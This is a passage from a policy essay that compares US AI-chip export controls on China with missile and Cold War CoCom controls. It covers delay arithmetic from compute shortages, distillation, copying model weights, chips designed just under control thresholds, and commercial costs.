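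This holds only if the aim is to have more computing power than China. If officials fear one particular use, such as designing a nuclear weapon, a few thousand chips may be enough, and the case looks much more like that of the guidance sets. The American government gave weapons design as one of its reasons for the 2022 rule, and a small leak of chips does far more damage to the aim of preventing it than to the aim of keeping a lead.

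Chips are much easier to smuggle than Iran's propellant ingredients, but the data centres that use them in bulk are hard to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power China has in one place, even if they can't tell where every chip came from.

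### How long a shortage of chips delays a model

The calculation here is an illustration, not a forecast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Suppose that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality fell at the same rate. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing could then match the rival's current model once the requirement had fallen tenfold. The delay in years would be:

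t = ln(s) / ln(r)

Here s is the size of the shortage and r is the yearly fall in the requirement. With s = 10 and r = 13, the delay is 0.90 years, or about eleven months.

The main weakness is that Roodman and Bye measured the price of using models, not the cost of training them. Prices also fall for reasons that wouldn't help a company under export controls, such as better chips that it can't buy. Competition matters too. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, which may be why the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower average of five- to tenfold a year. The answer depends heavily on which rate we use:

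| Assumed yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Delay from a tenfold shortage | Delay from a 25-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, when a score is new | 6 months | 9 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, upper figure | 12 months | 17 months |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower figure | 17 months | 24 months |
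| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years later | 18 months | 25 months |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the shortage, tightening controls has diminishing returns. At the 13-fold rate, going from a tenfold shortage to a 25-fold one adds only about four months. For the same reason, smuggling that raised China's computing by 10 per cent would shorten the delay by only about two weeks.

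Other writers give different figures. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects a fivefold advantage to give a lead of only three to six months. It argues that the computing power behind a single project matters more than the national total. American chips are spread over many companies, so China could make up some of the difference by concentrating its own. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and puts two-thirds of it into one national effort.

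The companies also provide a little evidence. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. According to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new American rule on overseas data centres could delay it until early 2027 or later. Insiders made these predictions a week after the rule took effect, and the companies would like it relaxed. If Moonshot is right, though, the arithmetic above is too optimistic for China, because a company that takes twice as long to release each model falls further behind each time.

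An eleven-month delay would be trivial for a missile program. India probably got its cryogenic engine 10 to 15 years late, and even that barely affected its missiles. A long delay can also outlast the government that wanted the weapon, but eleven months is too short for that, so the value of an eleven-month lead in AI depends on whether the leader can do something useful with the time.

### Distillation and copied models

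The calculation assumes that a company must use its own chips to reach each result. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets it benefit from a rival's computing instead. In a 2024 project described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models.

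A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither account is neutral, because the official's government wants to restrict distillation and the companies want credit for their own work.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying on it too much leaves a company dependent on others' breakthroughs. This suggests that distillation is better for following the leader closely than for overtaking it, and so is more likely to narrow the American lead than to end it.

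American companies can also make distillation harder. Z.AI's flagship was already late before the November rule, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion weights, which it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. If that is true, a better design made up for some of the computing power it lacked.

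Copying the weights themselves is a more complete way around the controls. At one byte per weight, a model with 750 billion weights takes up 750 GB, which fits on a portable hard drive. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Soviet and British bomb-makers who started from an American design still had to reinvent much of it, whereas someone who copies a model gets a working product immediately. They don't gain the skill to train the next model, though, and they still need hardware to run the copied one. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so it takes at least six to hold those weights and many more to serve many users. Chip controls therefore still limit how much a company can use a stolen model.

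Buyers of finished missiles needed a willing seller, and Libya couldn't find one for a better missile even though it had plenty of money. DeepSeek, however, publishes its models' weights, so any country can download them without asking a supplier. Once a company has published a model, controls on chips for China do little to keep others from getting it.

Some supporters of chip controls also want other measures. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American AI company, called for tighter limits on China's computing together with action against distillation. It would gain commercially from both. Chatham House, a British think tank, is much more doubtful about chip controls. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea of a permanent chokepoint. It proposes combining limits on training with checks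 on cloud customers and restrictions on who can use the strongest models, since evading all three would be harder than evading one. This fits the missile record, in which diplomacy, prosecutions and the loss of money together achieved more than any list of parts alone.

### Thresholds that makers design up to

Missile and chip makers have both designed products to fall just below control thresholds. Nvidia cut the link speed of its chips for China to 400 GB a second when the limit was 600. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Russia and India gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 km, then tested a longer-range version in 2017, the year after India joined the MTCR.

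The missile threshold limits what a buyer can do. A missile with a range of 280 km can't hit a city 500 km away, however many the buyer has. Chips can be combined far more easily than rockets if the links between them are fast enough, so limiting link speed made some sense, but 400 GB a second was still fast enough for DeepSeek.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) quotes an expert who thought a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate seems too high for a skilled team, because the two chips have the same computing power and DeepSeek needed only a small part of each H800 to cope with the slower links between chips.

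The missile regime also deals better with products that fall just under a limit, since governments are supposed to count the extra range a missile would have with a lighter warhead. The 2022 chip rule didn't allow for trade-offs between measures in this way, so the H800 stayed legal however high its computing score was.

The missile threshold has also aged better, because the distance between two cities doesn't change. In *H200*, an essay criticising American export controls, James Lewis recalls that the United States set a performance limit on computer exports in the 1990s. Buyers got around it by combining weaker chips, and chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep updating the limit. The same has happened since 2022, and the American government now considers sales of chips with computing scores over four times its original limit.

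### CoCom as a rival precedent

Many arguments about chip controls rely on CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, rather than the MTCR. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom is in some ways the closer precedent, because its target was a rival great power and its lists included computers. But its results do not show how well the MTCR worked.

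Ford (2022), who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, argues in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that the MTCR is poorly suited to great-power rivalry. He thinks even rivals can agree that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons shouldn't spread to more countries, but that they have no such common interest in limiting the spread of advanced conventional weapons, the category in which he puts the MTCR. He suggests basing controls on where goods are going as well as what they are. Chip controls already do this, and they don't need the consent of an MTCR member such as Russia. CoCom went further in another way by requiring every member's agreement for exports of the most sensitive goods.

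CoCom's record offers supporters of chip controls some encouragement. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that it worked, despite constant complaints at the time that it didn't. Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical, but they report several favourable estimates. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of the subject, thought the embargo probably helped delay Soviet military technology. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls said they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics.

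The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If acquiring that technology gained the Soviet Union about six years, a tighter embargo might have preserved much of the lead, although the episode is usually described as a failure. Both Pentagon figures are probably on the high side, because the department wanted strict controls.

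Lind and Mastanduno argue that such controls expand, let technology through and cause quarrels among allies. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. About 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal technology. Members also made exceptions for their own companies. The Nixon administration let an American firm sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Japan's Toshiba refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

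The growth they predicted has been uneven. The United States has widened its chip controls several times since 2022 but loosened them for the H200. Domestic politics can evidently push the controls in either direction, which makes them hard for allies and companies to plan around.

Galeev and Sastry's most important point is that an embargo's effect depends on how well the target uses the technology it gets. Soviet factories had trouble using Western equipment, and Galeev and Sastry describe ministries, a truck plant and even the Olympic committee competing for the same IBM computer. Soviet planning therefore accounts for some of the Western lead that CoCom's defenders credit to the embargo. Chinese companies are much better at using what they obtain, so a similar embargo would probably achieve less against them.

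Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Chinese engineers have found clever ways to use less computing power, but Huawei's output in 2026 is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so China's chip industry as a whole shows little sign of the effect so far. Similarly, when India was denied cryogenic engine technology, it stopped wavering over whether to build its own engine, but the denial probably still delayed it by years.

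The supplier coalition is weaker now than it was under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Washington also negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile before the next country's rules take effect. The coalition's weakness matters less for chips than it would for missile parts, because the United States needs only a few governments to cooperate. But if even one of them refuses, the others may be unable to make up for it.

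### Lost markets

Lewis's main objection is that export controls can destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. He says tighter American controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American makers out of business. Controls on satellites led European governments to subsidise their own component makers, and foreign manufacturers advertised their products as free of American export rules. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own. American software companies, by contrast, came to dominate their market after Washington relaxed its encryption controls in 1999.

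Of these cases, only the drones have much to do with the missile regime. Lewis's account is also short and doesn't separate the effect of the controls from other causes. For example, American machine-tool makers were also facing strong Japanese competitors.

Still, the argument is stronger for chips than for most missile parts. A company that can't export a propellant mixer to Iran loses very little. AI chips have an enormous civilian market, and the profits help pay for the next design. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

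But a supplier loses a foreign market only if someone else can serve it. Turkey built good drones within a few years, whereas Huawei, if Somala and Bye are right, won't be able to replace Nvidia for most foreign customers before 2030. China itself, however, may turn down American chips even when Washington allows the sale, as it reportedly did with the H200.

Lewis concedes that a few controls have worked, such as those on the know-how for making parts of military jet engines. This matches the missile record, in which skill and production equipment were usually harder to replace than finished parts. For chips, the closest equivalents are the machines that print them and the engineers who service those machines. Refusing to sell the machines also reduces Nvidia's revenue less than refusing to sell its chips, although the Dutch and Japanese companies that make the machines lose sales.

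### Slowing a determined state

Gallagher and colleagues looked at controls on missile, chemical and biological technology. They concluded that denial had "slowed but rarely stopped" states determined to get the technology, and had encouraged them to develop their own. India, Iran and Pakistan fit this description.

This result is discouraging for missiles, because a country that gets a nuclear missile ten years late still has it from then on. It may be good enough for chips if the American government mainly wants to stay ahead of China. The government would then need to keep the gap open by repeating the effort with every generation of chips, but it wouldn't need to stop China from ever training a particular model. If the aim is to prevent China from ever gaining a dangerous ability, the missile record gives little reason for hope, and the falling cost of AI makes the task harder each year.

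The study also found that cooperative arrangements lasted longer and worked better than denial, though they were weaker than some governments wanted. Several of the best results with missiles involved some kind of offer. Argentina got aircraft and a place in the regime, Brazil kept its space launcher, and South Korea had American protection. The United States has made no comparable offer to China in return for restraint in AI. In August 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip, and Lind and Mastanduno report that China relaxed its controls on critical minerals in exchange. The deal restored American industry's access to the minerals but did not limit what China could do with the chips.
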